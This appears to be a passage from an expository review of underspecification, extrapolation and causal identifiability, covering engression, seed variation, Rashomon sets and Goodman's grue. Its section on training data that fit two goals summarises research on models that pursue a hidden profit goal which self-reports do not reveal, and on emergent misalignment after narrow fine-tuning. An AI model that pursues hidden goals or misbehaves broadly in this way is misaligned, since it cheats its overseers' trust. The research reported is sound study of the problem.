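Shen and Meinshausen prove that g is identified exactly as far beyond the range of the training data as the noise extends, so noisier data identify more of g. If the noise is unbounded, an infinite sample identifies g everywhere, though a real sample contains few observations with extreme errors. Using this information requires fitting the full distribution of responses, because fitting only the mean discards it. Engression fits the distribution with a neural network that takes X and a random number as inputs. Even then, some predictions remain unidentified. For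 people who report 4.5 hours of sleep, the survey identifies the median anxiety, g(4.5), but not the mean, because some of them slept only 3.5 hours, where g is not identified.

Shen and Meinshausen tested engression on air-quality data, predicting one pollutant from another after training on only the lowest quarter of the input values. Engression's predictions stayed close to the measurements for some distance past the training range, then drifted away. Networks with the same architecture that were trained to predict the mean gave widely scattered predictions as soon as the inputs left that range.

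If the noise really comes after g, engression still gives a single answer, but it can be wrong. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic function observed at only two inputs, and prove that engression converges to the straight line through the two average responses. For the function x + x², observed at x = 1 and x = 2, that line is 4x − 2. At x = 4 it predicts 14, but the true value is 20. They consider this a useful fallback, since a quadratic fitted to two points could take any value at x = 4.

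The data can be evidence against the assumption. For instance, if the noise enters before g is applied, responses should spread out more where g is steep. But the data cannot establish the assumption, because the same responses could come from a function f(X, N) like the one in the section on hidden causes, which can take any values outside the support. *ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) extends engression to angles such as wind directions, and notes that smooth functions are enough for ordinary prediction but that extrapolation needs stronger assumptions about structure.

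### New combinations of familiar inputs

Researchers often test drugs one at a time and want to predict what two of them will do together. Suppose each of two drugs alone reduces the share of surviving cancer cells from 100% to 60%. A model in which the effects add and a model in which they multiply both fit these results perfectly, but the first predicts that the combination leaves 20% of the cells alive, and the second predicts 36%.

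Assuming that drug effects add makes it possible to predict the effect of every combination from data on each drug alone. But the prediction depends on the scale used, because effects that multiply on the original scale add on a log scale. The prediction is wrong whenever the drugs interact on the chosen scale.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, allow for interactions by using the same kind of noise as engression. With two drugs and one interaction, their model is

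Y = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + g(b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + noise)

The noise moves the weighted sum inside g to values that neither drug reaches alone, so single-drug data contain information about g at those values. Šola and colleagues prove that such data can identify the response to every combination of doses within the tested ranges. Their proof assumes that the noise is unbounded, the interaction part always rises with the noise, all the functions are analytic, and g is not a polynomial. If there are several interactions, the noise must also enter each of them in a sufficiently different way, because otherwise two models in which different drugs interact can match all the single-drug data.

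Tests on two large drug screens gave mixed results. The models trained on single drugs and then predicted combinations, with errors measured in units of the variance of the training responses:

| Screen | Interaction model | Additive network | Engression | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil (38 drugs) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC (101 drugs) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

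The interaction model was clearly best on the first screen, and the additive network on the second. Even the lowest errors were large. The networks that implement the interaction model do not enforce all of the theorem's assumptions, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

Another approach learns the scale on which effects add. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) studies experiments that switch off genes in cells. In its model, every cell has a hidden state, each perturbation adds a fixed shift to that state, and an unknown function f turns the state into measurements. If f is exponential, the shifts' effects on the measurements multiply, as in the 36% prediction for the two drugs.

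The training data identify the distribution of measurements under any linear combination of the training perturbations if three conditions hold. The function f, which maps the hidden state to the measurements, must be smooth and invertible. The hidden state must have a Gaussian distribution with a known number of dimensions, and the training perturbations must shift it in enough different directions. Under these conditions, for example, an experiment with gene A switched off and another with gene B switched off are enough to predict the measurements when both are off.

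If the state is one-dimensional, assuming that it is Gaussian determines f from untreated cells alone, apart from a mirror image. If the true state is not Gaussian, the model will therefore add up effects on the wrong scale.

The result also does not extend to genes that no experiment has targeted. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with a two-dimensional state, in which gene A shifts the first coordinate, gene B the second, and gene C both. Experiments on A and B identify f and the shifts for both genes, so the model can predict the effect of switching off A and B together. Switching off C would have the same effect, but there is no way to learn this from the data. On real data for pairs of genes, their method beat earlier deep-learning methods but did no better than a linear version of itself.

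### When the only answer is wrong

An assumption that narrows the possible answers to one can still select the wrong one. Rowan's example is a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic function. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and y = x², least squares gives the unique line y = x − 1/6. At x = 3, this line predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9.

In this case a careful analyst would notice the problem, because the line lies above the curve in the middle of the data and below it at both ends. But the misfit shrinks with the square of the width of the data's range. If x runs only from 0 to 0.1, the best line is never off by more than 0.002 within that range. A little noise would hide an error that small, yet the line's prediction at x = 3 is 0.3.

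Rowan concludes that a model generalises outside its training range only if it has the same mathematical form as the process that produced the data and the data identify its parameters. Rocha and colleagues similarly require the model to be structurally equivalent to that process. This requirement is sensible for exact predictions at any distance from the data, but too strict for approximate predictions nearby. Rowan's definition of generalisation allows any error below a chosen threshold in a chosen region, and the GELU network, which has the wrong form for x², stayed fairly close to x² up to x = 6, twice the training range. How far such an approximation can be trusted depends on how sharply the true function bends beyond the data, so a limit on that bending would have to come from knowledge of the system.

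## Models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere

The ten networks that Rowan trained differed only in their random starting points, yet their predictions diverged outside the training range. Much larger models trained on photographs, medical scans or text can also have equal test scores but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### One pipeline, many predictors

A predictor's *risk* is its average error on the training distribution, which can be estimated with a randomly chosen test set. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of predictors that have nearly the lowest possible risk and that a given pipeline could return. In an underspecified pipeline, F* has many members. This is harmless if they all behave alike wherever people use them. But if they differ on a new distribution, the pipeline can't favour the ones that do well there, because it compares predictors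 only by their risk.

A *structural* failure has a different cause. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink improves predictions because it reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph. The best predictor on the training distribution therefore has to use the ink, and it may fail on patients whom no doctor has examined yet. Retraining does not help, because a predictor that ignored the ink would have a worse test score.

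If the pipeline is merely underspecified, F* may contain a predictor that also works in the new setting. Choosing that predictor would not lower test accuracy, as with the choice between the sleep rule and the coffee rule in the first section.

### Retraining with new random seeds

Running the same pipeline several times can reveal which failure has occurred. If the failure is structural, every run has the same defect, but if it comes from underspecification, the runs can differ. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained each pipeline with new random seeds, which determine things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and confirmed that the runs had nearly equal test scores. Then they applied *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in some relevant way. They also checked whether the ordinary test score predicted the stress-test score,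 because if it did, one could keep the run with the best test score.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. On average, the copies got 75.9% of ordinary test images right, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger classifier, BiT, 30 times from a single pretrained checkpoint.

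| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

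The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run two standard deviations above the mean would classify 24.5% of the pixelated images correctly, and a run two below would classify 15% correctly. The runs differed much less on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted images, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

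The performance of ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the difference remained after allowing for sample size (p = 0.007). Two of the classifiers predicted probabilities that matched actual frequencies almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but one matched them better than the other on the new camera. The evidence was weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions, because sampling noise could explain the variation in accuracy for three of the four skin types tested.

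Linear models can have the same problem. People inherit many genetic variants together, so a genetic risk score usually includes only one variant from each correlated cluster. Any member of the cluster predicts about equally well in the population that supplied the data, but the correlations may differ in other populations. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants from the clusters. All had similar accuracy for British participants in a large health database, but their accuracy varied much more for the other participants. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, so choosing the best score for the British participants would barely improve accuracy for the others.

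Researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times. They then measured how strongly each model's associations between professions and gender correlated with US employment statistics. On the task of rating how similar two sentences are, the models performed about equally well, but this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, which suggests that pretraining partly determined the outcome.

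D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically. Any two training runs had the same error on the training distribution, but a small shift in the inputs chosen to increase one run's error could triple it while barely affecting the other's. A stress test that reveals a weakness in one run may therefore not reveal a different weakness in another.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

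In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of many models that explain the same data equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) defines the Rashomon set of a baseline model h₀ as

S_ε(h₀) = {h in H : R̂(h) < R̂(h₀) + ε}

where H is the class of models, R̂ is the error on the data and ε is a tolerance. *Predictive multiplicity* exists if some model in this set disagrees with h₀ on at least one input. The set F* is similar but contains only predictors that the pipeline could return.

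Research on multiplicity often concerns individual decisions, such as a loan application that one model accepts and an equally accurate one rejects. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), explanations of the models in a Rashomon set also often differ on which inputs mattered.

Two classifiers can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. For two ResNet-50 runs this limit is about 48%, and on average pairs disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images. But the limit applies only to the distribution used to measure the errors. On ObjectNet, pairs disagreed on 51% of images, compared with about 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of objects.

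*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to reduce disagreement among models: correcting labels that no good model predicts, using validation data to repair biases near a particular input, and finding pairs of models that disagree in a region and adjusting their predictions. The second requires labelled cases similar to the input in question, so it can't settle disagreements where no such cases exist.

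### New seeds for language models

Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the runs at each size more closely. For each context, they measured how far apart two runs' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

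KL(p, p′) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/p′(s)]

The sum runs over all tokens s, and it is zero only if the two runs assign the same probabilities.

Early in training, the runs became more alike as the models learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart as the models began to use context. Their average error still fell, which was possible because they had all started from nearly the same wrong prediction, that every token was equally likely. Later, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, but runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, the runs differed more after training than before it. These comparisons used text from the same collection as the training data, so they show disagreement on familiar kinds of input.

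Many results depend little on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, with three seeds each. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases the gap was at least 0.16.

Models with nearly equal test scores can differ much more on a new kind of input. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of people reading aloud. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the examples and which units training randomly switched off. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the share of words the runs got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings,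 it varied by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the first set did worst.

When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, sampling uncertainty about the gap between accents shrank ninefold, but the spread between runs with different seeds hardly changed. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech widened this spread, but increasing it to 960 hours with more varied speech generally narrowed it.

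### Training data that fit two rules or two goals

Average scores can hide that different runs have learned different rules. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. English does this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, but a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules fit the training examples, because the first auxiliary was always the main clause's. The rules give different results for "the unicorn that can sing does move", which the simpler rule turns into "can the unicorn that sing does move?"

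On test sentences that distinguish the rules, a model scores 100% if it always follows the English rule and 0% if it always follows the simpler one. The training text contained some sentences whose structure favoured the English rule and others whose structure favoured the simpler one. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models on each mixture of the two kinds. When 10% of these sentences favoured the English rule, some models scored near 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all of them favoured the English rule, some models still learned the simpler one.

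Training can also fail to determine a model's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created such a case by having language models assign crews to trading voyages. A model could follow a charter, under which qualifications count and crews that have had less work get priority, or it could maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both goals lead to the same choice of crew.

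Before this fine-tuning, some models had trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and some on unrelated text. The table shows how often they chose the charter's crew when the two goals conflicted:

| Model | Tokens of earlier documents | After charter documents | After unrelated text | After profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
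| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 5% |

Most of the other choices went to the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air made these choices 7%, 55% and 92% of the time. The same fine-tuning examples therefore led to nearly opposite behaviour, depending on what the model had learned before. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the table does not show how much the results would vary with a new seed.

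A few examples that distinguished the goals had a large effect. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the goal opposed to the earlier documents. In GLM-4.5-Air trained on charter documents, charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. After training on profit documents, profit choices fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues call both changes reversals, but in the second case the model still chose profit more often than the charter, 46% to 38%.

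Asking the models about their goals would not have revealed the difference, because the charter-trained models with and without the 2% of conflicting examples gave similar answers about the charter's contents and whether they preferred rules to profit.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar environments. The study covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 such environments.

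### Larger and smaller models

Some evidence suggests that larger models diverge less. The larger models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied became more alike late in training. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model four times as large, the runs differed by 2.66 points on Common Voice instead of 8.57. The repeat used three seeds instead of six, but that alone would narrow the range by only about a third on average.

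Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of two pretrained models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and retrained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each model. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at 25% (the level of guessing) or above. All of the larger model's runs scored around 25% or more. The low group scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format. The larger model was therefore more reliable at learning a skill, which is different from choosing between two rules that both fit the data.

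In the experiment on forming questions, larger models varied more between runs. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger model was more consistent, but they did not all follow the same rule. In the experiment with trading crews, the smallest model chose profit about 80% of the time regardless of the earlier documents, but those documents strongly influenced the larger models.

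In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated areas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied this in 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Larger models were more prone to it, and the correlation with size was 0.90 when the fine-tuning data were medical. The misbehaviour appeared late, after performance on the narrow task had nearly levelled off. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore do the task about equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

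These results suggest that larger models agree with each other more where the training data favour one answer, but not necessarily where two answers fit the data. Researchers disagree about whether enough scale would remove the ambiguity.

### Errors that every run shares

If equally good runs of a pipeline disagree, the pipeline is underspecified. Agreement does not show that the runs are right, since there may be too few of them to reveal a disagreement. If each run has probability p of producing a certain kind of predictor, the probability that none of n independent runs produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%, this is 59% with five runs and 0.5% with fifty.

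*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that retraining finds only the near-optimal models that the chosen procedures can reach, and that computing a neural network's whole Rashomon set is generally intractable. D'Amour and colleagues likewise describe retraining as a conservative indicator that does not explore F* exhaustively. Varying more than the seed can help. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models gave nearly the same estimate of disagreement as a set of about two million. The paper attributes the diversity of small sets to varying both the data and the models' parameters.

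Runs may also agree because the training method is always biased toward the same kind of function, such as a simple one. In the survey where evening coffee and poor sleep always coincide, a linear regression that picks the smallest coefficients predicts an anxiety probability of 0.2 + 0.3X + 0.3Z for every seed, where X is poor sleep and Z is evening coffee. For a coffee drinker who sleeps well, it predicts 0.5. The correct probability is 0.2 if anxiety depends on sleep and 0.8 if it depends on coffee, so every run is wrong by 0.3 even though the spread between runs is zero.

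Trained models also share errors. The speech-recognition model of Ginjala and colleagues made the most errors on Black speakers at every level of audio compression they tried. Changing the random seed changed that group's error rate by up to 4.68 points. A smaller change would not have meant that the model served the group well, since the error rate could be high with every seed.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a search for training runs that avoid this side effect. The researchers varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no strong run that behaved better on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. Comparing the runs with each other would not have revealed the problem they shared, but the researchers could recognise it because they had a separate measure of good behaviour.

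## Assumptions that favour one model over others that fit

If several models fit the same data and no new data are available, only an assumption can favour one of them. Some assumptions about the form of the equations are strong enough to identify the direction of causation even with only two variables. Other assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, are vaguer, and it is harder to say what they achieve.

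### Residuals that are independent in one direction only

In the Gaussian example, a linear model fits the data on sleep loss and anxiety equally well in either direction. This happens only when the noise is Gaussian. In 2006, Shimizu and colleagues proved that the joint distribution of a linear system determines its whole causal graph if the system has no loops or hidden common causes and all its noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian. They called this type of model the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM.

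Suppose a fair coin sets a person's sleep loss X to 1 or −1, another fair coin sets the noise N to 1 or −1, and anxiety is Y = X + N. This gives four equally common kinds of people. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1, so the residual (what the regression leaves unexplained) is N. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2, which is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y, so the residual is X − Y/2.

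| Sleep loss X | Noise N | Anxiety Y | Residual of Y given X | Residual of X given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

When we predict anxiety from sleep loss, the residual is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the amount of sleep loss. When we predict sleep loss from anxiety, the residual is always 0 for people with an anxiety score of 2 or −2, but never 0 for people with a score of 0. This second residual depends on anxiety, so no linear model with independent noise in which anxiety causes sleep loss can fit these data.

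A test of correlation would miss the difference, because least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with the input in both directions. Only a test of independence can reveal the causal direction, as Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. In the reverse regression, the input Y and the residual are both mixtures of the same two independent terms, the cause X and the noise N. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such mixtures can be independent only if every term that enters both is Gaussian. A linear model of two variables therefore has a reverse of the same form exactly when the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, as Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) state in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*.

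With more variables, the DirectLiNGAM algorithm looks for a root of the graph. A root is independent of the residuals from regressing the other variables on it. The algorithm then subtracts the root's contribution from the other variables and repeats the search. In a linear, non-Gaussian version of the chain from backlog to poor sleep to anxiety, this recovers both arrows, whereas conditional independences alone would leave three possible graphs.

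### Curved relationships

A curved relationship can also reveal the causal direction. Suppose a person's anxiety score is the square of the difference between their hours of sleep and 7, plus a little noise that does not depend on sleep. People with a score near 4 then sleep about 5 or about 9 hours, while people with a score near 0 all sleep about 7. The distribution of sleep given anxiety changes from two clusters to one, so sleep can't be a function of anxiety plus noise that does not depend on anxiety.

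This is an *additive-noise model*, Y = f(X) + N with N independent of X. The noise may now be Gaussian. Peters and colleagues prove that if X and N are both Gaussian, a reverse model exists only when f is linear. Other distributions allow further exceptions, but only when f, the noise and the distribution of X match in a special way. For almost any f and noise, the distributions of X that allow a reverse model lie in a space of at most three dimensions, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many. The exceptions are rare in much the same sense as the exact cancellations that violate faithfulness.

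For larger systems, Peters and colleagues propose an algorithm that works from effects back to causes. It regresses each variable on all the others and treats the one whose residuals depend least on the others as having no effects. It sets that variable aside, repeats the process with the rest, and finally deletes unnecessary arrows. An error in an early round carries over to later ones. A single linear arrow with Gaussian noise can also remain reversible even if the other relationships are curved.

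### Where the noise assumptions fail

If unmeasured job strain causes both sleep loss and anxiety, and all the terms are linear and non-Gaussian, the residuals are dependent whichever of the two is treated as the cause. An analyst who tests for this dependence will find that neither direction fits, and may suspect a hidden cause. But the algorithm of Peters and colleagues always picks the direction with the least dependent residuals, so it returns a direction even when neither fits. An earlier version of the algorithm stopped when no variable passed the test.

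Ni lists other problems. Measurement error adds a component to the mixtures, much as a hidden cause does. If the noise is close to Gaussian, the two directions differ so little that they may be impossible to tell apart in a finite sample. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship leaves dependent residuals even in the correct direction. Accurate prediction doesn't establish the direction either, because a reverse regression can predict well and still leave dependent residuals.

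Another assumption that identifies the causal direction, even with Gaussian noise, is that all noise terms have the same variance σ². If Y = bX + noise, then X has variance σ² and Y has variance (1 + b²)σ², so the variable that varies less is the cause. But the inferred direction depends on the units. Converting an anxiety score from a 10-point to a 100-point scale multiplies its variance by 100, which can reverse the inferred direction even though the causes are the same. Ni concludes that even standardising the variables is a modelling choice.

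Some researchers hoped to avoid such assumptions by training a neural network to recognise causal direction. In *Demystifying Amortized Causal Discovery with Transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) trained one on 15,000 artificial datasets, each with two variables and a known direction. The network did well on new datasets with the same kinds of mechanism and noise, but failed on kinds of mechanism absent from its training. Training on a mixture of kinds helped. This approach depends on assumptions as much as the older methods do, but the network's designers make them when they generate the training data.

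All these methods can reject a model but cannot establish one. If the residuals are independent only when sleep loss is the input, the data still fit a model in which anxiety causes sleep loss through a more complicated function f(Y, N), built like the rank model in the section on hidden causes. The assumption of additive noise excludes that model.

### Independent mechanisms and short descriptions

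A more general assumption, the *principle of independent mechanisms*, is that the mechanisms in a causal system neither influence nor carry information about each other. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, use the altitude and temperature of cities in one climate zone as an example. The physics that makes high places colder does not depend on how many cities lie at each altitude. A model in which temperature determines altitude would be odd, since heating every house in a city would not lower the ground beneath it.

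Assuming that mechanisms are independent is stronger than assuming that they are autonomous. A doctor's rule for choosing doses and the effect of the drug are autonomous, because either could change without the other. But they are not independent if the doctor knows the effect, because the rule will then carry information about it. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats independent mechanisms as an additional conjecture about nature, which the definition of a structural causal model does not imply.

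The principle is also informal, and *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) lists several ways to make it precise. In one, the slope of the function from cause to effect should be unrelated to the density of the cause. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X². The density of X is constant, so it carries no information about the slope. In the other direction, the function from Y to X is √y, and its slope is 1/(2√y), which is also the density of Y. This match would be a strange coincidence if Y were the cause.

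Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, developed a version based on the length of descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If X causes Y and the mechanisms are independent, then, up to a constant,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y))

An example of theirs translates easily to sleep. Suppose half of all people sleep badly. Their anxiety scores have a Gaussian distribution around 7, those of good sleepers have one around 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. To describe this with sleep as the cause, we need a fair coin and the numbers 7, 3 and 1. With anxiety as the cause, we first need a distribution of scores with two humps, which takes the same three numbers. Then we need the probability of sleeping badly given a score of y, which is

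1/(1 + e^(−4(y − 5)))

The numbers 4 and 5 in this formula follow from 7, 3 and 1, so two separate descriptions repeat information. The reverse model also does not explain the two humps.

No program can compute K in general, and researchers have samples rather than true distributions, so in practice they use the *minimum description length* principle. They choose a class of models, count the bits needed to specify a model and then the data given that model, and prefer the direction with the smaller total. The inequality above does not include the bits for the data, but Marx and Vreeken prove that when the models are the true distributions, the data take the same number of bits on average in both directions, so counting them does not change the comparison on average. With a finite sample and a restricted class of models, the result still depends on the choice of class.

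Neither description length nor any assumption about noise can favour one causal direction in the original sleep survey. Swapping X and Y leaves its table unchanged, so an assumption that treats the two variables alike must fit both directions or neither. The same is true of the two Gaussian scores with equal variances. Only knowledge specific to sleep and anxiety could favour one direction.

### Rival theories and growing evidence

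Philosophers of science have asked more broadly whether evidence can ever single out one theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Suppose a laboratory keeps volunteers awake and their anxiety scores do not rise. This result counts against the claim that poor sleep causes anxiety only if the questionnaire works, the volunteers resemble other people, and a few bad nights are enough to have an effect. Anyone determined to keep the claim can give up one of these assumptions instead.

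The philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He later made a much bolder claim than Duhem's, that physical theories can conflict even when each is compatible with all possible data. Duhem's point concerns how we respond to a failed prediction, but the rivals Quine described would never make different predictions.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that whether theories are equivalent depends on what people can observe and what else they know, both of which change over time. The survey alone can't show whether poor sleep causes anxiety or anxiety causes poor sleep, but a trial could. Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a theory indirectly, so theories with the same consequences can have different support. For example, if animal experiments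 showed that lost sleep disrupts the regulation of fear, they would favour the model in which poor sleep causes anxiety, even though both models fit the survey exactly.

The reply is convincing for causal direction, but less so for counterfactuals. The two models in the section on hidden causes predicted the same results for every possible trial but differed on which anxious people would have been calm after a good night. Researchers may find a measurement that shows in advance who would be anxious either way, but there is no guarantee that one exists. An airport that has to decide about night flights this year also can't wait for evidence that distinguishes the models.

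Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, also think that a causal claim can be definitive only if consistent evidence from several fields supports it. They consider simplicity one criterion among several, and criticise causal learning for treating its graphical assumptions as axioms. They could not find a study of real data in which the inferred graph passed every test of conditional independence.

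### Grue

Which of the theories that fit is simplest depends on the language we use, as Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). Call an emerald *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But emeralds first examined in 2100 or later will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

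"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the language treats as basic. If the basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, speakers would have to define "green" as grue if the thing is examined before 2100, and bleen otherwise.

The same trick works with hours of sleep. In the survey where everyone slept between 5 and 9 hours, average anxiety was 10 − h. Define a new measure of sleep

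s = h − 3 · max(0, 5 − h)

which equals h for everyone in the survey. The straight line 10 − s fits just as well as 10 − h and is just as simple in its own terms, but it predicts a score of 13 after 3 hours of sleep instead of 7. We can object that s has a bend at 5 hours. Someone used to s could object that h has one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, read Goodman's riddle as a problem of describing induction. Even with a guarantee that past patterns will continue, we would not know which of the many past patterns to extend. Goodman's answer was to extend predicates like "green" that have a long record of use in predictions. This policy is sensible, but it relies on the history of our language, not on simplicity.

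Kolmogorov complexity reduces the dependence on language without removing it. An object's shortest programs in two programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. This difference hardly matters for objects that take millions of bits to describe. But the descriptions of two causal models may differ by only a few words, as those of "green" and "grue" do, and then the choice of programming language can decide which model has the shorter description.

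### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, extend this worry to every possible way of continuing the data. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example, someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong on all three days in the remaining one. Each rule is therefore wrong half the time on average across the eight histories, whether it predicts that the past will continue or predicts the opposite.

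Similarly, if we average over all ways of labelling the inputs outside a training set, every learning algorithm has an error rate of 1/2 on them. Even cross-validation, which picks the method that did best on held-out data, then does no better than picking the method that did worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) takes the theorems to show that an algorithm performs well only to the extent that it matches the distribution of problems it is used on, and denies that they recommend giving every problem equal weight. Knowing that real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough to choose between two algorithms, because an uneven distribution could favour either. Wolpert also argues that any attempt to derive a preference for simplicity from probability theory alone must hide an assumption about the distribution of problems.

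Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the sceptical reading that no algorithm is better justified than another. Giving all histories equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. After two tasty mornings, two histories remain, one with a tasty third morning and one without, so the first two mornings are no evidence about the third. They see no reason to accept this assumption and think Wolpert should have to defend it. They do accept the weaker result that every algorithm that uses only data fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds.

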